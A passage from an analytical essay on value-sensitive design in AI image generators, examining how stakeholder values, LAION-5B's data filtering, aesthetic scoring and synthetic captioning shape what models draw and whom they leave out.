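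He also warns that a system that keeps learning can lose values its designers built in. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, call this "disembodying" a value, and they want designers to monitor AI systems while they are in use and redesign them where necessary. In image generators, the loss is usually easier to trace. A released model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so a value disappears when the developer retrains the model or a hobbyist fine-tunes it. In both cases someone decided to change the model, even if they didn't foresee losing the value.

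### Which values should win, and who counts

Value-sensitive design does not tell the textbook company whether to side with the artist or the editor. In *What Values in Design?* (2011), Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that the approach lacks a clear way to identify stakeholders and an ethical theory for deciding between conflicting values. She also warned against inferring what designers ought to build directly from what people value. A survey showing that most textbook buyers preferred male botanists, for example, would not make a male default fair.

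Alan Borning, who co-wrote the 2006 account, later criticised it with Michael Muller in *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012). They objected to the earlier account's claim that some values are universal and to its use of general lists of values without enough context. They wanted published studies to include more of what participants had said and to make the researchers' own standpoint clearer.

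A small experiment illustrates their worry about universal values. In *Augmenting Photo Elicitation Methods*, Figoli, Arzberger and colleagues (2025) asked six doctoral students to define well-being. Five began with physical and mental health. After three rounds of discussing AI-generated pictures, their definitions had diverged. One student now stressed nature and community, and another included beauty and isolation. The study had no comparison group, so the definitions might have diverged after any long conversation. But the results suggest that a survey measuring only whether people value well-being would miss much of the difference in what they mean by it.

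The 2006 account already contains part of a reply. Friedman and colleagues claim that only certain values are universal, treat that claim as empirical, and expect people to differ more as values are described more concretely. For example, Inuit families living in an igloo had conventions that protected some privacy but did not use separate rooms. Friedman and colleagues also call their list of values incomplete and offer it as an aid to thinking.

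To handle conflicts, Friedman's group later developed a technique called value dams and flows. Designers first look for "dams", features that some stakeholders strongly oppose, even if only a few do, and try to avoid them. They then look for "flows", features that many people want. Value-sensitive design lacks an ethical theory, but Brey classifies it as an approach within computer science, not ethics. On that view, designers can get their moral principles from elsewhere, as Umbrello and van de Poel do when they add principles from work on AI for social good.

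These replies give designers more guidance but don't settle who has the authority to decide. Artists may strongly oppose training on their work, which would make such training a dam. Yet the company that wants the data also runs the exercise, chooses whom to ask and can decide that the opposition is not strong enough. Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) note in *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* that toolkits for AI developers recommend involving stakeholders but offer little guidance on how to find them.

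### What people value in image tools

The same difficulty arises in studies of image tools. In *A Value-Oriented Investigation of Photoshop's Generative Fill*, Swift and Chattopadhyay (2024) studied a tool that adds, removes or extends parts of a picture, with or without a prompt. In November 2023 they collected 2,666 posts from Reddit and the photography site DPReview. They removed irrelevant posts, first with a topic model and then by hand, and analysed the remaining 566 for recurring themes.

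Users praised the tool for touching up and extending pictures, and one wrote that it had cut a ten-hour working day to two. They disagreed more about creativity. Some liked that beginners could now do work that once took years to learn, while others feared that nobody would be able to tell human work from a program's. Some missed the pride of retouching a picture themselves, or the inspiration of travelling to a rainforest for a photograph, which a faster tool could not give them. Users also disagreed about Adobe's content rules. One wanted the rules to prevent fake nude pictures of real people, but others complained that they blocked legitimate work with nudity.

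The study therefore found disagreements within a single group of direct stakeholders. It does not report how many people held each view, and people who post on forums may differ from other Photoshop users. The forums also left out most people whom the edited pictures might harm, such as those who appear in fake nudes, who are unlikely to be discussing the tool on r/photoshop.

### Disability organisations as curators

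Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, started with people whom image models portray badly. The team, mostly from Microsoft, paid three organisations to define what makes a good picture of their members and to collect examples. The organisations represent people with vision impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and people with dwarfism in the United States. A project lead from each worked on the study three days a week for three months.

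The leads began with about ten pictures they liked and explained why each was good. They then chose their main themes, consulted members and gathered a library, aiming for 400 images. For each image, they described why it represented the community well and marked up to five important people, animals or objects. Finally, they rated new AI-generated pictures so that developers could use the scores to evaluate or adjust models.

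An American and a Kenyan organisation made different choices even though they represented people with similar disabilities. The American organisation made family and celebration central, while the Kenyan one gave more weight to education. The Americans preferred the term "people with dwarfism", and the Kenyans "people of short stature". An outside team with a single category for dwarfism would probably have missed both differences.

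Members of the same organisation disagreed too. At a workshop for 16 people with vision impairments in Nairobi, some feared that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes, although they also saw that leaving such pictures out could marginalise rural members. The project lead proposed consulting people in the countryside, and this empirical investigation corrected his idea of his own community. On later visits he met many farmers with vision impairments, which he had not expected, and he added farming to the library.

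The organisations also had to decide how to handle consent. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments excluded pictures showing strangers and asked schools and guardians for permission to photograph children. The American organisation had adults donate pictures from their own childhoods. Both reconciled representation with privacy much as the textbook company might, though for hundreds of images rather than hundreds of millions.

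The project still left some people out. No rural members attended the Nairobi workshop, and the Kenyan organisation for people of short stature did not reach its elderly members in its consultation. Microsoft's researchers also chose the basic structure of the libraries, with themes of roughly equal size to suit later training and testing. This structure was hard to reconcile with the variety of people's lives, and the leads ended up with some themes much larger than others. Thieme and colleagues have shown that organisations without AI expertise can make detailed curatorial decisions when someone gives them time, money and suitable tools, but they have not yet shown that the libraries improve a model.

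### How image models picture values

Values can also enter an image generator through the prompt. De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, asked what models draw when a user names a value, as in "a successful person". They wrote a positive and a negative prompt for each of 70 values, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image each made 50 pictures per prompt, 28,000 in all.

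Another model described the people, clothes, objects, setting and action in each picture. Software grouped similar descriptions into 121 types of scene, which the researchers combined into 56 broader situations, such as office work. To measure variety, they calculated an effective number of situations:

N = 1 / Σ p²

Here p is the share of pictures showing a given situation, and the sum covers all the situations that appear. If 50 pictures are spread evenly over five situations, N is 5. If 46 show the same situation and the other four each show a different one, N is about 1.2, although five situations appear in both cases.

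For positive values, N averaged 3.5. Of the pictures of success, 62.8% showed a man in a suit at an office desk. Pictures of pleasure often showed a woman in swimwear on a beach, or one in a silk robe with a glass of wine. Across the positive values, 89% of pictures showed one person alone. The wording "a person" explains only part of this. Prompts such as "an image representing success" still produced a lone person in 78.4% of pictures, against 90.4% for the original wording in the same comparison.

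De Rosa Palmini and colleagues also compared the models' images with an existing survey in which people from different cultures had listed situations where each value mattered to them. The effective number of situations was 15.2 in the survey answers and 3.46 in the images. The comparison is rough, because listing situations is a different task from drawing one picture, but the survey included examples of success, such as athletic training and passing exams, that were mostly missing from the models' images.

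The study measures how narrowly a model depicts a value when the prompt names only that value. The pictures don't reveal which values the models embody, because a model can draw success as office work without promoting success, and without its developer admiring offices.

The researchers then tried to increase variety for the 20 values that had the least. They had a language model invent scenes that a generator rarely drew, such as people of different ages celebrating at home, and added these to the prompts. The effective number of scene types for FLUX.2 rose from 3.3 to 18.7. Some increase was inevitable, since the researchers had supplied 20 different scenes for each value. But the models could evidently draw these scenes, so much of the narrowness came from their defaults rather than a lack of ability. Visual quality scores hardly changed for FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image but fell from 5.41 to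 4.04 for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

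## Choosing the training data

An image model's defaults depend partly on its training pictures, so whoever selects those pictures has some influence over the output whenever a prompt leaves details open. Few developers explain how they selected theirs. The best-documented case is LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion links to pictures with captions, which the non-profit LAION released in March 2022.

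*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how and why the LAION team built the dataset of that name. OpenAI had released CLIP but not the 400 million image-text pairs used to train it, and other companies had published neither their data nor their models. The team wanted outsiders to be able to train such models and inspect the training data.

### From web pages to 5.85 billion pairs

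A person looking at one picture per second, full-time, would need 781 years to see them all. LAION therefore used software to select the pictures, following rules its volunteers wrote. The last step in the table is a filter LAION later applied to the English part of the dataset.

| Step | What is kept | What is lost | Who set the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | About 3 billion web pages in each recent snapshot | Pages the crawler did not visit | Common Crawl, and site owners who can turn crawlers away |
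| Extraction | Pictures of at least 5 KB with alt text of at least 5 characters | Pictures without a description, very small pictures, duplicates | LAION, but web authors decide whether to write alt text |
| Language split | Everything, in three groups: English, other languages, undetermined | Nothing at this step | LAION, with Google's language detector |
| Similarity filter | English pairs scoring at least 0.28, others at least 0.26 | About 90% of 50 billion candidates | LAION, with OpenAI's CLIP |
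| Safety filter | Nearly everything, with a score for explicit content | Pictures that the software took to be illegal | LAION, then whoever trains a model |
| Aesthetic filter | 600 million English pairs scoring at least 5 out of 10 | About three-quarters of the English pairs | LAION for the score, Stable Diffusion's developers for the choice of subset |

Common Crawl, an American non-profit, has archived web pages since 2008, and LAION had no say in which pages the archive held. Schuhmann and colleagues reason that site owners who allow the crawler onto their sites have consented to the crawling. They concede that people in the photographs may never have agreed to the upload, and nobody notified those people.

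The extraction step favours websites that routinely supply alt text. Buschek and Thorp report in *Models All The Way Down* that fewer than 40% of pictures on the web have any. SlidePlayer, a presentation-sharing site, contributed 72 million pairs and seems to fill in alt text automatically with the words on each slide. The shop platform Shopify contributed 140 million. Its sellers often write alt text to rank higher in search engines, so they have little reason to describe what a blind visitor would want to know. For example, the alt text for a seed merchant's photograph of a botanist might contain only the name of a tomato variety.

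For the similarity filter, software computed the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of each picture and its text. Beaumont (2022) writes in *LAION-5B*, the dataset's online announcement, that people chose the cut-offs after inspecting test results. Buschek and Thorp write instead that the team compared trained models on benchmarks, but LAION's own account is probably better evidence. Buschek and Thorp calculate that raising the cut-offs by just 0.01 would have removed another 937 million pairs, 16% of the dataset.

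A high similarity score doesn't prove that a caption is informative. Most of the highest-scoring pairs are pictures that contain printed words, with alt text that repeats those words. An accurate caption can also score low if it uses names that were rare in CLIP's training data. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that their filter passes on CLIP's biases, which outsiders can't fully assess because OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data. Hong and co-authors (2024) audited CLIP filtering on another web dataset, DataComp, and found that the filtering excluded data associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates.

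The language split removed nothing, but it affected later steps because LAION gave aesthetic scores only to pictures with English captions. The language detector also labelled 34 million captions as Luxembourgish, a language with about 300,000 speakers, but most of those Buschek and Thorp checked were in English or another language.

LAION left most of the explicit and violent pictures in the dataset so that researchers could study them. Its software flagged about 3% of pictures as sexually explicit, and whoever trained a model had to decide what to do with them. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset linked to more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse. *LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Original Sin of Generative AI* (Salvaggio, 2024) recounts that LAION had neither consulted child-safety experts nor checked its links against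 known lists of such material. LAION withdrew the dataset and later published a revised version, Re-LAION.

Schuhmann and colleagues had warned that using models trained on the raw dataset in production would be "neither safe nor responsible". Yet Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, helped to pay for the dataset, and LAION gave the aesthetic subset to the model's developers. They were university researchers, so giving them the data arguably fitted LAION's advice to use it only for research, but the model they trained soon became available to the public.

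### Scoring pictures for beauty

The aesthetic filter relies on a small model called the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. It estimates how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-AESTHETICS*, describes the second version, which takes a picture's CLIP embedding, a list of 768 numbers, and computes a weighted sum:

score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₇₆₈e₇₆₈ + b

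Here e₁ to e₇₆₈ are the numbers in the embedding. Training on people's ratings sets the weights w and the constant b. Because the formula is a weighted sum, a change in the embedding that adds half a point to one picture's score adds half a point to any other's. So blur can raise a night scene's score and lower a portrait's only if CLIP encodes the two kinds of blur differently.

LAION had also trained more complex networks, and some predicted the ratings slightly better. LAION chose the simple network because the pictures that network ranked highest looked best in the team's "subjective view".

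In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the predictor's history from public material such as code, data files and blog posts. The fullest account was in an unlisted YouTube video, which they found through an old message on LAION's Discord server. In the video, LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, explains how he combined three sets of ratings.

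| Rating set | Pictures | Raters | Median ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 photographs from online contests | Members of the photography site dpchallenge.com | 201 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) | 146,372 AI-generated pictures | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 pictures from LAION-5B, collected to teach the predictor about text in images | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

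Schuhmann included each set once because that looked best to him, much as designers who use what Akrich calls I-methodology treat themselves as typical users. As a result, about 60% of the pictures were contest photographs taken before 2012. Buschek and Thorp looked up the contest site's 50 most active reviewers, and of the 41 who gave a location, 95% lived in the United States, Canada or Europe. In SAC, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings. According to a warning in its documentation, they were mostly Western AI developers and enthusiasts, with a taste for fantasy and the "nerdy".

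The three sets also measure different things. Members of dpchallenge.com judged how well a photograph suited a contest's theme, while the raters for the other two sets judged pictures without a theme. "AVA: A Large-Scale Database for Aesthetic Visual Analysis" reports that contests on unpleasant themes, such as fear, drew lower scores, and that people disagreed most about unconventional photographs. AVA includes the full spread of votes, but LAION trained on the averages, so a picture that everyone found acceptable could count the same as one that half the voters loved and half disliked.

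Schuhmann asked for volunteers to improve the predictor, but LAION had not released a new one by January 2026. Thoukydidis and hlky call the rating sets limited in *COLLABORATION BETWEEN LAION AND THE STABLE HORDE* and announce a plan to collect more. Hlky had meanwhile retrained the predictor with a newer CLIP model, but on the same three rating sets.

The predictor influenced most of Stable Diffusion's training, but not all of it. The developers first trained the model for 237,000 steps on the general English subset and for 194,000 on high-resolution pictures. They then trained it for 905,000 steps, about two-thirds of the total, on pictures with high aesthetic scores. A plain snapshot of a botanist could still affect the model during the early steps, but the developers left it out of most of the training.

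### Which pictures score highly

Taylor and colleagues also audited the predictor on three collections. The first was the LAION-Aesthetics dataset itself, about 1.2 billion pictures that score at least 4.5. They compared the captions of the 625,000 pictures scoring 6.5 or more with those of the whole collection, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(w) = log [ P(w | score ≥ 6.5) / P(w) ]

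P(w) is the share of all captions that contain the word w, and P(w | score ≥ 6.5) is the same share among only the captions of pictures that score at least 6.5. A PMI of zero means the word is equally common in both sets of captions, and a positive value means it is more common in the captions of the high-scoring pictures.

Words for women had the highest PMI of all the identity terms tested. Words for men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims were rarer in the top captions than in the whole collection, while words for Christians, Hindus and Buddhists were more common. Only 20 of the top captions contain "lesbian" and 9 contain "transgender", compared with 15,706 that contain "woman" or "women".

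These counts are based on captions, which may not accurately reflect what the pictures show. The caption "Botanist in her greenhouse" describes a woman but contains neither "woman" nor "women". Taylor and colleagues point out that writers also seldom mention that someone is white. The search for "white" presumably also matched many captions about white dresses and walls. To find out whether pictures of women score higher, researchers would have to label the pictures directly or compare scores for pairs that differ only in the person's sex.

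Taylor and colleagues interpret the result as a male gaze, the tendency of Western art to show women for men's pleasure. But they also found that nudes were among the lowest-scoring genres in WikiArt, a collection of mostly Western paintings, which counts against this reading. Only 3 of the 1,923 nudes reached 6.5.

The audit covered pictures scoring above 6.5. Stable Diffusion's developers used those scoring at least 5, a subset almost a thousand times as large, so the audit does not directly show what that model's data lacked. It is more relevant to the many research projects that fine-tune or test models on the top subset. Artists have a particular interest in that subset because many of its pictures come from sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell work, such as DeviantArt and 500px.

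### Culture or medium?

The second collection was 249,351 public-domain pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more: 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs and four other works. The printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige made 55 of them. No work from the departments of Islamic, Egyptian or Ancient West Asian art reached 6.5, and none from the department that covers Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor reproduces an "imperial gaze", a way of judging art by white, Western tastes.

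The museum's departments, however, differ in medium as well as culture. Some hold mainly paintings or photographs, and others hold pots, statues and jewellery.

| Department | Pictures | Median score | Scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
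| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

European sculpture and decorative arts have almost the same median as the arts of Africa, the Americas and Oceania. Greek and Roman art, which Western critics have admired for centuries, has the lowest median. This suggests that the medium explains much of the difference, a possibility that Taylor and colleagues also raise. A photograph of a vase in a museum catalogue looks little like a contest photograph, wherever the vase comes from. A fairer test of cultural bias would compare works in the same medium, such as Persian and European paintings of similar subjects.

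Whatever the cause, a curator who filters by this score removes the African sculptures from the training data. This is a problem for anyone who wants a model to draw them, even if the predictor would score a European statue just as low.

WikiArt gives clearer evidence about style, because its 81,444 works are mostly Western paintings from roughly the same hundred years. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works scoring 6.5 or more. Of the 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, 208 scored that high, compared with one of 762 by Picasso, none of 479 by Dalí and none of 4,968 abstract paintings.

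The score seems to favour recognisable, picturesque scenes more than photorealism, which Taylor and colleagues suggest it measures. Impressionist paintings have a slightly higher median than Realist ones, and Hokusai's prints are far from photographic. LAION may not have intended to penalise Picasso, whose low scores are probably a by-product of choosing contest photographs and a simple formula. Only retraining the predictor on other ratings could confirm this.

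### What disappears along with explicit pictures

The audit of LAION's predictor did not involve training an image generator, so it did not measure how much the filter changes a generated picture of a botanist. In 2022 OpenAI did train models with and without a filter, which removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2. The model trained on the filtered data drew women less often. A likely reason is that women appear in a large share of the sexual pictures on the web, so removing these also removes many pictures of women.

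OpenAI's remedy was reweighting, which means letting some of the remaining pictures count for more during training. Suppose a dataset has 500 pictures of women and 500 of men, and a filter removes 100 of the women and 20 of the men. Women's share falls from 50% to about 45.5%, and men's rises to about 54.5%. If each remaining picture of a woman then counts 50/45.5 ≈ 1.10 times and each picture of a man 50/54.5 ≈ 0.92 times, the balance is even again. In general, each kind of picture gets the weight

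weight = share before filtering / share after filtering

Reweighting can correct how often women appear, but the company first has to notice that something is missing. Reweighting also can't restore a kind of picture that the filter has removed completely.

Filters for text corpora can have similar side effects. Dodge and co-authors (2021) audited C4, a large collection of web text for training language models. Its creators had removed every page that contained a word from a list of banned words. Dodge and co-authors found that this filter removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities. A page of health advice for gay men, for example, can contain the same banned words as a pornographic page.

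### Filtering in 2026

Some recent projects use written phrases in place of human ratings. Lehman Pavasovic, Vallaeys and colleagues (2026), in *WaiT for the Signal*, a paper from Meta and two Paris universities, collected about 40 million pictures to train an image generator. They first discarded every picture whose shorter side was under 1,024 pixels. They then used SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type as CLIP, to compare each picture with three approving phrases, including "a professional photograph with great composition", and three disapproving ones, including "a low resolution amateur snapshot". If a is a picture's average similarity to the approving phrases and b its average similarity to the others, the aesthetic score is

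p = eᵏᵃ / (eᵏᵃ + eᵏᵇ)

where k is a scaling constant. The team kept pictures with p above 0.05. The constant matters, because with k = 1 the score could never fall below about 0.12 and the filter would remove nothing. With a larger k, it removes only pictures that are clearly closer to the disapproving phrases.

Anyone can read the six phrases, which makes this method easier to inspect than ratings by 18 unnamed volunteers. But readers can't tell from the phrases which pictures SigLIP 2 places near "professional" or "amateur". That depends on the captions in its training data, which in turn depend on whose photographs people on the web describe in such terms. Two of the three approving phrases also mention photographs, which may put drawings and paintings at a disadvantage. The lenient cut-off limits the harm, and an audit like the one of LAION's predictor could measure it.

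Dataset builders also still use numerical scores. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes an open dataset of 103.8 million image-text pairs that a team at Jasper Research selected from 2.9 billion. Most of the candidates came from LAION and COYO, a similar web collection. From these two, the team kept only pictures of at least 512 by 512 pixels with an aesthetic score of 5 or more, which left about 91 million, or 3%. It excluded the non-English part of LAION because it considered translating captions more reliable than using the noisy originals. However, translating captions doesn't add back the pictures that appear only on pages in other languages.

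MONET's safety filter is much stricter than LAION's. The team used only LAION pictures that remained after the Re-LAION revision, then removed any picture that at least one of three classifiers flagged as explicit. This rule lets fewer explicit pictures through but discards more harmless ones, so it makes sense to check which people it also removes from the data, as OpenAI did. Other models then wrote new captions for the remaining pictures.

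### What outsiders know about commercial data

Companies that sell image generators disclose much less. Stability AI named LAION as a source for early versions of Stable Diffusion. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, it mentions only "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". Taylor and colleagues suspect that lawsuits and criticism have made developers more cautious. They also note that LAION's predictor has helped to filter companies' internal datasets, and Buschek and Thorp report that Midjourney fine-tuned its model on the aesthetic subset, but neither fact shows what these companies use today.

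Secrecy also distorts comparisons between developers. Outsiders found the abuse images in LAION-5B because LAION had published its links. Schuhmann and colleagues argue that most companies crawl the web in the same way. If so, those companies' datasets may have contained similar material, but outsiders could not check. Publishing the links also carried a risk, since anyone could follow them. After the Stanford report, several websites took down their tools for searching the dataset. Salvaggio points out that artists then lost a way to check whether their work was in it.

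Researchers who don't have access to the training data can only test what the models produce. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested image models on 300 cultural items, from foods to festivals. One was banku, a Ghanaian dish that the study classes as a dumpling. The word alone produced a picture of a bank, and adding "Ghana" produced a man. When the prompt also said that banku was a type of dumpling, the image showed a dumpling, but it looked generic to people who identify with Ghanaian culture.

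Rege and colleagues attribute such failures to web data that contains few examples from the Global South, but the failure could have begun at almost any step. Perhaps the crawler found few Ghanaian cooking sites, or the sites had no alt text. Perhaps CLIP gave plenty of well-captioned photographs low similarity scores because its training data had hardly any banku, and the filter removed them. An aesthetic filter might have rejected home cooks' snapshots. Each problem would need a different remedy from a different organisation, and only someone with access to the data at every step can tell which one occurred.

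## Captioning: which features a user can name

A model trained on thousands of photographs of banku can still be unable to draw the dish on request if the captions never use the word. The choice of pictures limits what a model can draw, and the captions determine how much of that a user can ask for.

If captions say "red" beside red tomatoes and "yellow" beside yellow ones, these words help the network to restore the noisy pictures during training, so it learns to use them. If no caption mentions colour, the network can learn only how often each colour occurs. For a feature that captions never mention, an ideal model would therefore follow this rule:

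P(feature | prompt) = share of training pictures with that feature, among pictures with captions like the prompt

Suppose 80% of the pictures captioned "a botanist" show men, and no caption mentions anyone's sex. Given the prompt "a botanist", a model that fits this data perfectly draws men 80% of the time, and adding "female" changes little. Users can control only the features that captions name, but they don't have to use the same words, since the text encoder gives related words similar embeddings. A model trained on captions that use "red" but never "crimson" may still respond correctly to "crimson", but some caption has to name the colour in some way.

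### Three captions for one photograph

*Concadia* (2021), a dataset built from Wikipedia, separates descriptions, which replace a picture for someone who can't see it, from captions, which give context to someone who can. A newspaper caption names the minister and the occasion but doesn't need to mention her blue jacket. Alt text is supposed to be a description, but people often write something else. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023), the paper on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, shows a photograph of a bathtub with the alt text "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk". Even accurate alt text tends to leave out background objects, positions, numbers, colours and sizes.

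A synthetic caption is a description of a picture that another model writes, usually a vision-language model. In *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared synthetic captions with the original texts for 400,000 web pictures. The original texts averaged 10 words, and the captions from two vision-language models averaged 118 and 154.

A hypothetical photograph shows a Kenyan botanist in her sixties, who uses a wheelchair, examining an orchid in a greenhouse.

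| Caption | What it puts into words | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Alt text: "Dr Njeri Mwangi, botanist, Limuru, 2019" | Name, occupation, place, year | Sex, age, skin colour, wheelchair, orchid, greenhouse |
| Short synthetic caption: "A woman holding a white flower" | Sex, the flower and its colour | Name, occupation, place, age, skin colour, wheelchair, greenhouse |
| Long synthetic caption: "A woman with short grey hair and a green apron sits in a bright greenhouse, holding a white orchid in her left hand. Clay pots line the shelves behind her." | Sex, hair, clothes, posture, setting, kind of flower, position of objects | Name, occupation, place, skin colour, wheelchair |

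A single photograph has almost no effect on a model, so the table matters only if thousands of captions follow the same pattern. If they were alt text like this, a later user could ask for "a botanist" but would have little control over the picture. If they were long captions, the user could arrange the greenhouse in detail, but the model would have trained on far fewer examples of the word "botanist", because occupations are often not visible. None of the three captions would help a user ask for a botanist in a wheelchair, although the dataset contains a photograph of one.

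### The DALL-E 3 experiments

OpenAI's captioner was a language model that also received CLIP's embedding of the picture. Betker and colleagues first trained it on ordinary pairs of pictures and texts, and it learned to leave out details, as people do. They then trained it further on a small set of captions that described only the main subject, and this version wrote the short synthetic captions. A second version, trained on long captions that also covered the surroundings, style, colours and any visible text, wrote the descriptive ones. For the bathtub, the short caption mentions a white modern tub on a wooden floor, and the long one adds three pendant lights, a potted plant and "a serene and relaxing ambiance".

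The team trained three otherwise identical image models on the same pictures. One used only the original texts, one used 95% short synthetic captions, and one used 95% descriptive synthetic captions. Each model then produced 50,000 pictures from captions set aside for testing, and the team used CLIP to measure how well the pictures matched the captions. Both models trained on synthetic captions scored slightly higher than the first model when the test prompts were original texts, and much higher when the prompts were long descriptions.

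Betker and colleagues mixed some human-written text in with the synthetic captions because image models pick up any regularity in their captions. If every caption begins with "a" or ends with a full stop, a prompt that doesn't may work badly. They compared blends with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% synthetic captions. The 65% blend did so poorly that they dropped it halfway through. Among the others, blends with more synthetic captions always scored higher, though the differences were under one point out of 100. DALL-E 3 used 95%.

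The paper concludes from the three-model comparison that synthetic captions have "no downside". An average CLIP score is weak evidence for so broad a claim, because it would barely change if a model stopped recognizing a few thousand rare names. The paper's limitations section describes this kind of failure. Given a botanical drawing, the captioner often invented a genus and species, even when the correct name was printed on the page, so DALL-E 3 was unreliable when a user asked for a particular plant, such as *Arum dioscoridis*. The captioner was also bad at stating where objects were, and DALL-E 3 was bad at following phrases like "to the left of".

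### Long captions call for long prompts

A model trained on long descriptions works best when it receives one, but most people type a few words. OpenAI therefore used GPT-4 to expand each prompt before passing it to DALL-E 3. On DrawBench, a set of difficult test prompts, expansion raised the share of DALL-E 3's pictures that a vision-language model judged correct from 70.4% to 81.0%. The gains were smaller for DALL-E 2, from 49.0% to 52.4%, and Stable Diffusion XL, from 46.9% to 51.1%. This is consistent with DALL-E 3 depending more on long prompts, although the three models also differ in other ways.

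The instructions to GPT-4 contained a sample answer for the prompt "a man holding a sword". It describes a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest, holding a blade that glows blue. None of these details, including the pale skin, are in the prompt. OpenAI had chosen long captions to give users more control, but this choice also meant that the details users left out had to be filled in, and OpenAI used a language model to add them.

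### When no caption mentions a feature

With real photographs, researchers can't easily tell whether a model's behaviour comes from the pictures or the captions. *Moving Alphabet* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Purdue University, avoided this problem by using videos that the researchers made themselves. Each video shows one to three letters moving across a black background. Software randomly picks each letter's font, colour, size, rotation, speed and direction, and writes a caption such as "A medium light green lowercase x in handwritten font, rotated 315 degrees". The researchers therefore knew exactly what each video contained and could change the captions without changing the videos.

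In one experiment they removed every mention of a single attribute, either size, colour or direction, and left the rest of each caption complete. They trained a model on the result and repeated this with four random seeds per attribute. An ideal model would have drawn the three sizes equally often, as in the training videos. The measure of skew was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which in its usual form is

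KL = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the share of generated letters with a given value, such as "large", and q is its share in the training videos. KL is zero if the shares are the same.

| Attribute removed | Possible values | Mean KL | A simple pattern with about that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3 | 0.029 | One size at 45%, instead of 33% |
| Colour | 10 | 0.099 | One colour at 26%, instead of 10% |
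| Direction | 4 | 0.006 | One direction at 30%, instead of 25% |

For size, the KL ranged from 0.003 to 0.056, so one run was almost even and another drew one size perhaps half the time. The colours drawn most often differed between runs, so the developer can hardly have chosen them. Zheng and colleagues call the skew in size the largest, although their figure for colour is higher. Direction stayed nearly even because the captions still gave each letter's starting and final position, so the model could infer it. Captions of photographs contain similar clues, such as "her".

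Zheng and colleagues conclude that leaving out an attribute makes it uncontrollable and does not preserve its natural distribution. The loss of control follows from the design, because no caption connected the word "large" with a large letter. The change in distribution is real but easy to overstate, since most of these skews from the training shares are small. The videos also contained every size equally often, so no size was in the majority. If 80% of the pictures of botanists in a dataset show men, that imbalance probably matters far more than drift between training runs. Measuring that drift would require a similar experiment with photographs, repeated over several runs.

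The researchers also trained 35 models on captions with different shares of missing and false details. They scored how closely the pixels of the generated letters matched the correct ones, in decibels, with higher scores being better. The score was 12.3 with perfect captions. It fell to 4.8 when captions mentioned only 30% of the details, and to 4.3 when they mentioned all of them but got only 30% right. Most of the drop from false details occurred between 99% correct, where the score was 12.4, and 95% correct, where it was 6.6.

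That threshold can't apply directly to real pictures. In Yu and colleagues' preliminary study, GPT-4o judged that 17% to 20% of the objects named in captions were not in the picture, whether people or models wrote them. Developers have still trained good image generators on captions from such models. The false details about the letters were random and the models were small, which may explain the difference.

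The repair experiments may be more relevant, since they concern what a developer can still correct later. Further training on up to 10,000 correctly captioned videos fully repaired a model trained on captions that left out 10% of the details. It recovered less than a fifth of the loss when the training captions left out 30% or more, and did almost nothing when they were at least half wrong.

### Instructions to the captioner

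Since 2023, most developers have used synthetic captions, so someone has to decide what the captioner should describe. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the report on an open image model, says developers should design captions around what they expect users to want. It argues that a model is unlikely to learn a capability that its captions never describe, and that rewriting the prompt later can't make up for this. The Boogu team tested several vision-language models on counting, spatial relations, style, visible text and matching attributes to the right objects. For each aspect, it chose the best model and instruction, then combined the answers into one caption. Where most models failed, it used specialised models or human experts.

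A captioning instruction is a script in Akrich's sense, because it contains assumptions about what future users will ask for. The Boogu team also relied on imagined users in its tests, having a vision-language model write prompts for 27 kinds of user, from novices to professionals. Records of real prompts would be a better guide to demand, but even they would leave out indirect stakeholders. A botanist who uses a wheelchair may want pictures of botanists to include people like her, even if she never writes a prompt.

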